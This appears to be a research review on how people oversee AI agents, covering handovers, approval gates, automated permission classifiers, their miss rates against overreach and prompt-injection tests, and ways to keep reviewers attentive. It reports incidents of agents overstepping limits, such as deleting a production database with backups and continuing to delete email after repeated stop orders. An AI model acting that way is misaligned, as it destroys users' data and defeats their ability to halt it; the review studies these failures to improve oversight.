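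In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded how people and a browser agent pass control between them. Twenty people each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice. In the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. The person's steps took 24 of the 117 seconds. People stepped in less when they had chosen the task, taking 0.9 of the 7.0 steps.

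Users often took over because the agent had made a mistake, was stuck in a loop or couldn't operate a menu. Some acted early to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Others realised what they wanted only after seeing the agent's choice, such as a brand of toothpaste they disliked. Some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, while others made short corrections and returned control each time.

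Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But these predictions don't reliably show when users should step in, because if users overlook a bad action, the training data records it as a step that needed no intervention.

When the user hands control back, the agent may not know what the user has changed. Feng and colleagues report that Operator could stop taking screenshots while the user dealt with sensitive information. This protects privacy, but the agent must then inspect the page again before continuing, or it might act on a choice the user has just reversed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a test of a related skill, in which simulated users send new instructions partway through a browsing task. These simulated users don't operate the browser, so the test doesn't cover a full takeover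 and handback.

### Coming back to a task

The driving model fits best when a person returns after a long absence. Suppose an agent has spent three hours reorganising a database and now asks to delete a table. The engineer has to remember the goal, find out what the agent has done and work out whether anything still uses the table. The engineer can click "allow" long before they are ready to decide, just as a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

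*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should make this return easier with an interface that shows the task's current state, the available actions and any question that needs an answer, so that the user doesn't have to reread the conversation. In the prototype, Orvlet, each task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen, and the agent's question stays there until the user reads or dismisses it. The examples are small jobs such as playing music and running a timer, and a three-hour database task would be much harder to pick up again. The paper doesn't measure how long people take to recover the context.

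Experiments with agents give some support to the idea that quick decisions can be poor. In Hossain's experiment, the group with the weakest prompt decided fastest and caught the fewest unsafe actions, but it also had the least information. No participant had to return to a task after hours away.

### An agent can usually wait

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second, whereas a paused agent can often wait for hours. The reviewer is therefore limited mainly by the effort of rebuilding context, not by reaction time. Designers can't work out how long an approval should take from the takeover times that Liang and colleagues reviewed. Even with hours available, a reviewer might answer in five seconds to get back to other work.

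The decision is also different. A driver can turn the wheel slightly, see what happens and correct the movement. A reviewer usually has to accept or refuse a whole action, and may not see its effects until much later. Letting the reviewer edit the action gives back some of this control, but not the continuous feedback that a driver gets.

Drivers may go months without a takeover request, while an agent's user may answer dozens of prompts a day, often from several agents. Repetition makes drivers faster but may make reviewers less careful. Tang and colleagues warn that constant requests from the agent are a burden, and suggest that either side should be able to start a handover. Jin and colleagues point out that grouping requests reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent request.

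A Level 3 car must also detect when it needs the driver. Agents often don't detect when they need help. The agent in the aquarium task, for example, guessed a price and carried on. The user then has to find the error unaided, like a Level 2 driver whose car gives no warning.

### When the clock matters

Some tasks do more harm the longer the agent waits. During an outage, customers can't use the service. The price of a share may move before someone approves a trade, and a caller may hang up while an agent waits for permission to offer a refund. In these cases, the reviewer's response must fit within a deadline:

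time until harm ≥ noticing + rebuilding context + deciding + carrying out the action.

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop overnight. At 2:00, it finds that the database's disk will be full in 20 minutes, after which the shop can't take orders. It asks the engineer on call for permission to delete a folder of old backups. The times below are assumptions.

| | Full check | Quick approval | Full check with a good summary |
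|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Rebuild context | 9 minutes | None | 4 minutes |
| Decide | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Delete the folder | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Space becomes available | 2:21 | 2:10 | 2:16 |
| Compared with the 2:20 deadline | 1 minute late | 10 minutes early | 4 minutes early |

The quick approval saves the most time, but the engineer hasn't checked whether the folder holds the shop's only usable backup. A good summary lets the engineer check properly before the deadline. Even with one, if another agent's request occupies the engineer for six minutes first, the space is freed two minutes too late.

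The agent could also gain time by doing something safe and reversible, such as pausing uploads of product pictures so that the disk fills more slowly. If this added ten minutes, there would be time for the full check. The engineer could allow this action with a standing rule, so the agent wouldn't need to wake anyone first.

Some actions happen too fast for anyone to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but that also gave permission to delete data. An approval gate might have stopped the deletion, and a token with narrower permissions would have prevented it even if the reviewer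 wasn't paying attention.

Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its immediate effect. In 54 of them, the system was operating with high autonomy. The incidents come from reports by journalists and others, so these counts don't measure how often such failures happen.

### Stopping halfway

Pausing an agent can do harm if it has completed only part of an action. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new system, deleting each old record once it has copied it. If the user stops it halfway, neither system holds all the records. Stopping an agent while it is installing an update could leave the computer unable to start.

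Feng and colleagues therefore ask what should happen to work in progress when a user interrupts. The software might stop immediately, finish the current step or undo recent changes. No single choice suits every task, so designers should settle this before the agent starts. For the customer records, the agent could finish copying the current batch and then wait, keeping all the old records until the move is complete.

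A user can undo an agent's action only if the agent hasn't destroyed what's needed to reverse it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire section of a drive. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list. It couldn't restore the stranger's place, and a backup of the user's own files wouldn't have helped.

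People also disagree about what a good recovery looks like. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has installed a malicious update. The agent could disconnect the computer, remove the update, restore a backup or wipe the disk. The study collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans for various kinds of harm, and people tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent therefore shouldn't assume which repair its user would choose.

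Li and colleagues used these judgements to train a model that chooses between recovery plans, and tested it on 50 computer tasks. Human evaluators rated its recoveries 120 Elo points above those of the basic agent, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The method applies only after someone or something has detected the harm, so recovery may start too late if nobody notices the problem.

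### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to review her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to her posts, which Willison reproduces, the same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the model's limits. Compaction removed the instruction to wait.

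The agent began deleting messages. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer where it was working. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

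Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails. One command in the screenshot targeted messages from before February 15 that weren't on a list to keep.

Yue's original instruction and her orders to stop were both text the model was supposed to follow. Yan cites the incident as evidence that such an instruction may not work as an enforced limit. If separate software had held every deletion for approval, losing part of the conversation wouldn't have removed the restriction.

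It is unclear why the stop messages failed. The model may not have received them between steps, or it may have received them and continued. One of its commands included a note to "keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop was running as a single command, it would have continued even if the model had obeyed the messages and proposed no further actions.

OpenClaw has recognised more stop phrases since version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The version number matches the day after Yue's post, but the entry for the change doesn't mention her. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that abort a run when sent as a separate message, including all three of her orders. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, and users must ask the agent to end a background process.

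A dependable stop button has to work without relying on the model to stop itself. It should block new tool calls, end any running commands and, if necessary, cut off access to the email account. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, for example through another device or an administrator.

### The same input in a different mode

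Cockpit automation has many modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators considered mode confusion a likely explanation. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. Pilots used the same knob for both settings, and the display showed the angle as "-3.3" and the rate as "-33".

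Pilots can also lose track of which mode the automation is in because it changes mode without a direct command, for example when the plane reaches a chosen altitude. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that this makes it harder for pilots to know what the automation is doing. As a result, a pilot who has pressed no wrong button may still fail to step in.

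Agents can cause similar confusion. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four settings for messages that arrive while the agent is working. For example, a user might write "Leave the newsletters alone" during an inbox clean-up.

| Setting | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | The agent normally receives it after the current tool calls finish |
| Followup | It waits until the run ends |
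| Collect | It waits until the run ends, and the software may combine it with other messages |
| Interrupt | The software aborts the run and starts a new one with this message |

A user who thinks the agent is in interrupt mode when it is in followup mode might watch it delete every newsletter before it receives the user's message. In Claude Code, a user who gets past one prompt by choosing the option that also turns on automatic review may later expect prompts that never appear.

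Jin and colleagues recommend that familiar controls keep their meaning and that the interface show when an action is no longer available. For a permission prompt, this would mean stating next to the button whether the user's answer also affects later actions.

### Which comparisons have researchers tested?

Research on agents supports some parts of the driving and aviation models, but other parts are still analogies.

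| Idea | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| People interrupt, take over and hand control back | Guo and colleagues observed this in 20 users |
| A fast answer can be a poor one | Hossain's results are consistent with it, but the prompts also differed |
| A longer absence makes the next decision worse | An analogy with other kinds of automation |
| An earlier request leads to a better decision | An analogy with driving |
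| An agent may continue after a user tells it to stop | Incident reports show that it happens, but not how often |
| Users lose track of an agent's mode | An analogy with aviation, made plausible by how the products work |

Researchers could test the effect of absence by calling people back to a paused agent after five minutes, an hour or a day. Each person would judge the same mixture of good and bad actions, with as much time as they wanted. The experiment would need to record what people checked as well as how long they took, because someone who returns after a day might spend ten minutes recovering the context and still miss a bad action.

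## Can an automated check take over routine approvals?

An automated reviewer can check the thousandth request of a session the same way as the first, so it is a natural candidate for the routine approvals that tire people out. Estimates of how many bad actions it lets through depend heavily on what each test counts as bad.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode uses cheap checks first and saves the expensive ones for actions that the cheap ones can't settle. Anthropic described the order in March 2026:

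1. The user's own rules apply first, along with a built-in list of safe tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. Auto mode sets aside "allow" rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the later checks.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead unchecked, since the user can review and undo them through the project's version history.
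3. Everything else goes to a classifier, here a language model that decides whether to block an action. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same action again and reasons step by step before deciding.

An attempt to delete old branches from a shared server would reach the last step, where the classifier should block it because the request was vague and the deletion is destructive.

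The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This means the agent's explanations can't influence the classifier's decisions, and hostile text in a file or web page never reaches it. But the classifier also loses some context. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. By August, Anthropic had started giving it selected facts, such as whether code is going to a public destination.

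When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended and has no way to ask the user, the software ends the run instead.

### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 simulated data leaks.

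| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Without the reasoning step, the automated check wrongly blocks about 850 of every 10,000 actions, or roughly one in twelve. The reasoning step reduces that to about 40, but it also lets through more bad actions.

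Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks are probably mistakes. If 10 in 10,000 actions are bad, the classifier stops about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five of every six blocks are false alarms. A person who had to judge every block might soon approve the blocked actions by habit. If the block is returned to the agent instead, the agent usually needs just one more attempt.

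The 17% is a rough figure, based on about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on that.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, but the classifier may treat the request as consent. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version that was better overall.

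### What do people add to the classifier?

Anthropic reports that in the tester study, the classifier stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers didn't, and the testers stopped six that the classifier didn't. Subtracting from the totals gives the other cells of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
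| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command flagged by either the classifier or the tester would stop 800 + 6 + 137 = 943 commands, but would raise the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers added little because they missed most commands and tended to miss the same ones as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. The commands that got past the classifier may have looked less dangerous.

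The system would have done much worse if these testers had the final word. If they had to confirm each block, and the classifier's warnings did not affect their decisions, the system would stop only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%. A warning should make people more careful, but perhaps not careful enough. In Yan's experiment, a model escalated every overreach to people, and they still approved 46%.

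A fresh reviewer who sees only a few requests could catch more of the classifier's 116 misses than the testers did, since the testers were busy coding and sometimes 50 prompts into a session. The next table shows the combined catch rate if reviewers caught other shares of those misses. The last three reviewer rates come from elsewhere in the tester study and from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

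| Reviewer | Share of the classifier's misses caught | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, as measured | 5% | 89.6% |
| Testers at their early-session rate | 17% | 90.9% |
| Hossain's participants, conventional prompt | 45% | 93.9% |
| Hossain's participants, best interface | 76% | 97.4% |

The higher figures are optimistic because they assume that the classifier's misses are no harder to recognise than other bad actions. They also require a way to choose which actions the reviewer sees. The choice can be based on possible harm, for example by sending a person every change to a production database. Basing it on the classifier's verdict would leave out the dangerous actions it labelled safe.

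### Why flagged sessions are weaker evidence

Among the flagged Claude Code sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity it tested.

Users here chose the mode themselves instead of being assigned one at random, and they may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious harm even if both modes are equally safe. The bias could also go the other way if cautious people prefer manual approval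 for everything.

Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, different false alarm rates could also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode do serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all six. If they also flag 94 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. It also drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data.

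### Tests by other people

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, while missing about 2% of those the old one caught. This is good evidence that the changes did more than fit known examples. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary work.

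Researchers outside the company have found much higher miss rates with different tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on jobs such as managing servers, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Among the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

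Part of the reason is that auto mode is designed not to check edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of the 253 actions. But among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. The result suggests that the classifier's difficulty with consent, which Anthropic had seen in a handful of misses, becomes severe when instructions are unclear. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

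In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (September 2026) studied permissions that an agent doesn't need. They took 97 everyday tasks, such as paying rent or booking travel, generated tool calls that each task didn't require, and recorded which calls five protective systems would allow. They gave more weight to more harmful calls. An unnecessary read counted 1, and an irreversible action involving other people or money counted 27.

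| | Auto mode | The other four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | 30% | 8% to 13% |
| Simulated attacks whose necessary calls would all have run | 13% | 3% to 8% |
| Legitimate calls refused, on the same subset | 1% to 3% | 5% to 40% |
| Fall in tasks completed, in percentage points | 3 | 0 to 46 |

Auto mode was the most permissive of the five and interfered least with legitimate calls. Some of the 30% reflects its purpose, which is to stop serious harm, not to restrict an agent to the minimum. That purpose explains its results on the simulated attacks less well. But these weren't coding tasks, and Sharma and colleagues had to prompt the agent to propose calls it might never have made by itself.

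*Shall We Approve?* measured how often tasks ended in harm rather than how the reviewer judged each action. Each of its 682 coding tasks could go wrong, for example by deleting data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 10.0% when the paper's own reviewer, Caper, replaced auto mode's classifier. Caper sees what a command did in a test run. In a separate setup outside Claude Code, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and in 6.7% with Caper.

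These results support checking effects as well as text, and the extra evidence barely increased the reviewer's cost or delay. But the results don't measure the product Anthropic sells, because the researchers used a different company's model as the agent and another as auto mode's classifier. They also ran each task only once. They had an interest in promoting their own system, as Anthropic did in its tests.

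### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files the agent can change and normally blocks internet access. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to do anything outside it. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends requests for approval to a separate model instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way forward after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

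OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for real overreach to compare with Anthropic's 52 cases. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI employees had approved. The 0.9% it refused isn't an exact false alarm rate, because people approve some bad actions and the reviewer may have been right to refuse them.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what an automated reviewer should see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer reads the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, and can look up missing facts. That should help it work out what an action will affect, but also exposes it to the agent's justifications and to hostile text. When Anthropic gave its classifier the same kinds of material, the classifier was worse at catching overreach.

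Codex interrupts the agent after Auto-review refuses three times in a row, or 10 times in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not check harmful actions inside the sandbox. *Shall We Approve?* left Auto-review out because most of the harm in its tests would have happened inside the sandbox.

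Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with permission checks switched off, so the Claude results reflect the models' own resistance more than the effect of auto mode. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Willison would like more independent confirmation of the Claude results.

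### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the default in less than five months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Anthropic offers auto mode as an optional preview, starting with Team plans |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| August 14 | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans |
| Claude Code version 2.1.283 | It becomes the default on every plan, in the terminal and VS Code |
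| Late October | It becomes the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The dates of the first two changes come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and the version number comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic announced the October change on the 22nd, to take effect the following week, and said it would email Enterprise plan administrators before changing their default.

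In March, Anthropic presented auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission prompts altogether, but called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. The August results don't overturn that judgement, because the testers weren't careful reviewers. The results support the new default for people who click through prompts, but careful reviewers now have to switch auto mode off to keep the protection they had.

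The October change goes further beyond the evidence. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published results only for Claude Code. The everyday tasks in Sharma and colleagues' study are closer to what people do in a general-purpose app, and auto mode was the most permissive system on those tasks.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Some users also keep control of messages to other people. Vorwerck describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each comment Claude writes on a colleague's pull request before it goes out.

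When approval prompts disappear, people increasingly review finished work instead of individual commands. Anthropic's customer stories show this shift, though they are chosen to sell the product. One of Zhou's agents ran from 10 pm until 5 am and left him three pull requests to read in the morning.

There may also soon be too many finished changes for people to read. The number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese trade-press summary of a company post. Anthropic now uses a classifier to sort changes to Claude Code's own code by risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest need two.

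Between June and September, the share of changes that the Claude Code team had to reverse fell by more than 40%, while the number of changes more than doubled. Better models or better automated tests could explain the fall as easily as better use of reviewers' time. The team also releases changes in stages and can quickly switch off a faulty feature, whereas an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

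## What keeps reviewers attentive, and how can review be tested?

No matter how good automated checks become, people will still have to review some high-stakes actions carefully. Airports and breast-screening clinics have worked for decades on keeping people attentive during this kind of task. Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for people who oversee agents, including breaks, waiting periods, questions and planted errors. Most are still proposals. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people check an AI tool's work, but the evidence that any of these remedies improves attention comes from other fields.

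### Breaks, changing warnings and forced pauses

If attention fades with time at a screen, rest should restore it, but it is unclear how often people need breaks. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of shift planning, finds that studies of how long people should work without a break often contradict each other, possibly because the jobs differ. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, radiologists mostly got better the longer they worked. They could take as long as they needed over each image, as people can with a permission prompt, so breaks may matter more for someone watching an agent live.

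Ten minutes of rest in every hour would take a sixth of a reviewer's time. Rotation may take less of it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a job with AI and doing it without, which would also keep their skills in use.

Another remedy is to change how warnings look. In the brain-scanner experiment by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, this slowed the fall in brain activity, but the result doesn't show that a reviewer would refuse more bad actions. A drawback is that reviewers must look for the important details in a new place each time.

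A gate could also lock the "allow" button for a few seconds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier experiments in which a delay prevented slips in easy searches, where people press the usual button by reflex, but didn't reduce misses in difficult searches. A delay might therefore stop a reviewer from approving an obviously destructive command by habit, but it probably wouldn't help them notice a subtle problem. A short "undo" period might work as well, because people correct reflexive slips when they can. Locking the button for five seconds on each of 100 prompts would add more than eight minutes, and the reviewer could look at something else during each lock.

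Reviewers can be required to answer a question before they approve an action. Before approving the deletion of old branches, for example, a user might have to enter how many of them contain unmerged work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what assumption the approval rests on, or having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To trust or to think* (2021), which Dissanayake and colleagues cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these measures can reduce overreliance on AI. They studied people making decisions with AI advice rather than approving an agent's commands. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

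Reviewers who are asked the same question every time will soon give the same answer out of habit. That is harder to do when the correct answer depends on the action, and if the software can check the answer, a wrong one shows that the reviewer hasn't understood the prompt.

### A second reviewer

Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. An approval gate could use a stricter rule and let either of two reviewers block an action.

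Suppose two people review each action, and each catches 45% of bad actions and refuses 8% of acceptable ones, as people using the conventional prompt did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.55² = 70% of bad actions and refuse 1 − 0.92² = 15% of acceptable ones. They spend a combined 32 seconds or so per action. One person using the best interface in that experiment took 33 seconds, caught 76% and refused 14%. Improving the prompt would therefore help at least as much as adding a second reviewer, for about the same reviewing time.

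The calculation also overstates how much a second reviewer helps, because people tend to miss the same things. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other often does too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe the experiments on double reading as inconclusive, since some found that it reduced misses of rare targets and others didn't. A second reviewer should help most when they know something the first one doesn't. For the branch deletion, the second reviewer could be the colleague whose work is on the branches.

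Anthropic requires two approvals for the riskiest changes to Claude Code. Because this is a working rule rather than an experiment, it doesn't show how much the second approval adds.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the most experience with planted test items. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system in which software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the scan of a passenger's real luggage. The screener examines the combined image as usual. When the screener reports the threat, the machine immediately shows that it was a test.

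Threat image projection shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their catch rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work.

Screeners caught 88% of the planted threats at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, and about 80% and 90% in earlier studies. Anthropic's testers did far worse, but they were busy coding, whereas screeners are trained people whose whole job is to look for weapons.

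Airport screeners' scores on planted images probably overstate how many real threats they would catch, because some of the images look fake. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, and 34% were rated unrealistic. Some had technical flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those projected into bags.

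Screeners who learn to spot fakes might look for flaws in the image instead of weapons. But scores for catching planted threats partly reflect skill, since people who catch more of them also do better in certification tests. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

### Do planted items improve detection, and does it last?

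Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items help people find the real ones. In one experiment, 32 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each person searched 150 ordinary displays twice, once with nothing added and once with 50 planted displays mixed in, which added a third to the work. Every planted display contained a target, and people received feedback after each one. Detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no reliable change in false alarms.

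People got better at finding only the kinds of target that the researchers had planted. When all the planted displays contained one letter, people didn't get better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from Wolfe and colleagues' research on baggage searches, where adding a common tool helped people find rare tools, but adding a common water bottle didn't help them find guns. At an approval gate, planting only dangerous deletions might do little to help reviewers notice a leaked password.

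Feedback made planted items more useful but wasn't essential. Without it, people missed about 30% of the planted targets and never learned that those targets had been there. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people detected rare targets more often when researchers falsely told them they had missed some. Planted items can also make people expect more targets, without anyone lying to them about their performance.

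Chen and Howe found less benefit from planted images, which they compared with double reading at about the same workload. Students searched simulated mammograms, and the planted images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. When the simulated tumours were easy to confuse with the background, the students caught more of them, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The students had become more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one.

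The signal detection model from earlier shows why the two studies could differ. With a sensitivity of 2, equal costs for both kinds of mistake and 1 bad action in 1,000, the best reviewer caught only 0.7% of bad actions. If planted items make 1 prompt in 50 bad, the odds against danger fall from 999 to 1 to 49 to 1, and the best threshold becomes

*x* = (2 + ln 49) / 2 ≈ 2.95.

The reviewer now catches about 17% of bad actions and refuses about 0.16% of acceptable ones. This is a good tradeoff because few acceptable actions look suspicious enough to cross the new threshold. When acceptable and bad actions look more alike, the same shift in threshold makes the reviewer refuse many more acceptable ones. So planted items should work better for plainly destructive commands than for doubtful cases of overreach.

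The gain may not last once planted items stop appearing. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched 1,000 luggage images, of which 2% contained a weapon. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a weapon, and gave feedback only in those blocks. People then found the rare weapons as often as the common ones, but false alarms also rose. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies in that research that improved detection. But Chen and Howe say the effect of such a block wears off within a few dozen images. Becker and colleagues measured their gains while planted items were still appearing, so their experiments don't show whether the gains last afterwards.

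The most important result, whether screeners catch more real weapons, is hard to check. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that didn't, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. But airports can differ in other ways, and the performance data are secret.

### Designing a test for an approval gate

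A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally showing them a prompt for a dangerous action that no agent has proposed. The test needs careful design because reviewers respond to it with the same buttons that control real tools.

**A planted test prompt must be harmless by design.** It should not be connected to any tool, so that clicking "allow" can't run anything. It also must not change any settings. If a reviewer chooses "don't ask again", the software has to discard that choice, or the test will create a real standing rule. The reviewer's answer shouldn't count as approval or refusal of any real action the agent is waiting to take, and the log should label the entry as a test.

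**Reviewers should know that tests happen** and how the company will use the results, but they don't need to know when the next test will come. Telling them needn't spoil the effect. Chen and Howe told their students about the planted images and the reason for them, and the students still seem to have caught more targets. After each test, the software should immediately reveal that the prompt was planted, because a gate depends on people believing that prompts describe real actions. If the reviewer approved the planted prompt, the software should also point out the danger.

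**Tests should appear throughout the session.** Random timing makes them hard to predict, and testing both early and late shows whether scrutiny falls. Repeated tests would also make it possible to track the same people through a session, which Anthropic's experiment couldn't do. The software should hold tests back during an emergency, when even a short interruption could do harm.

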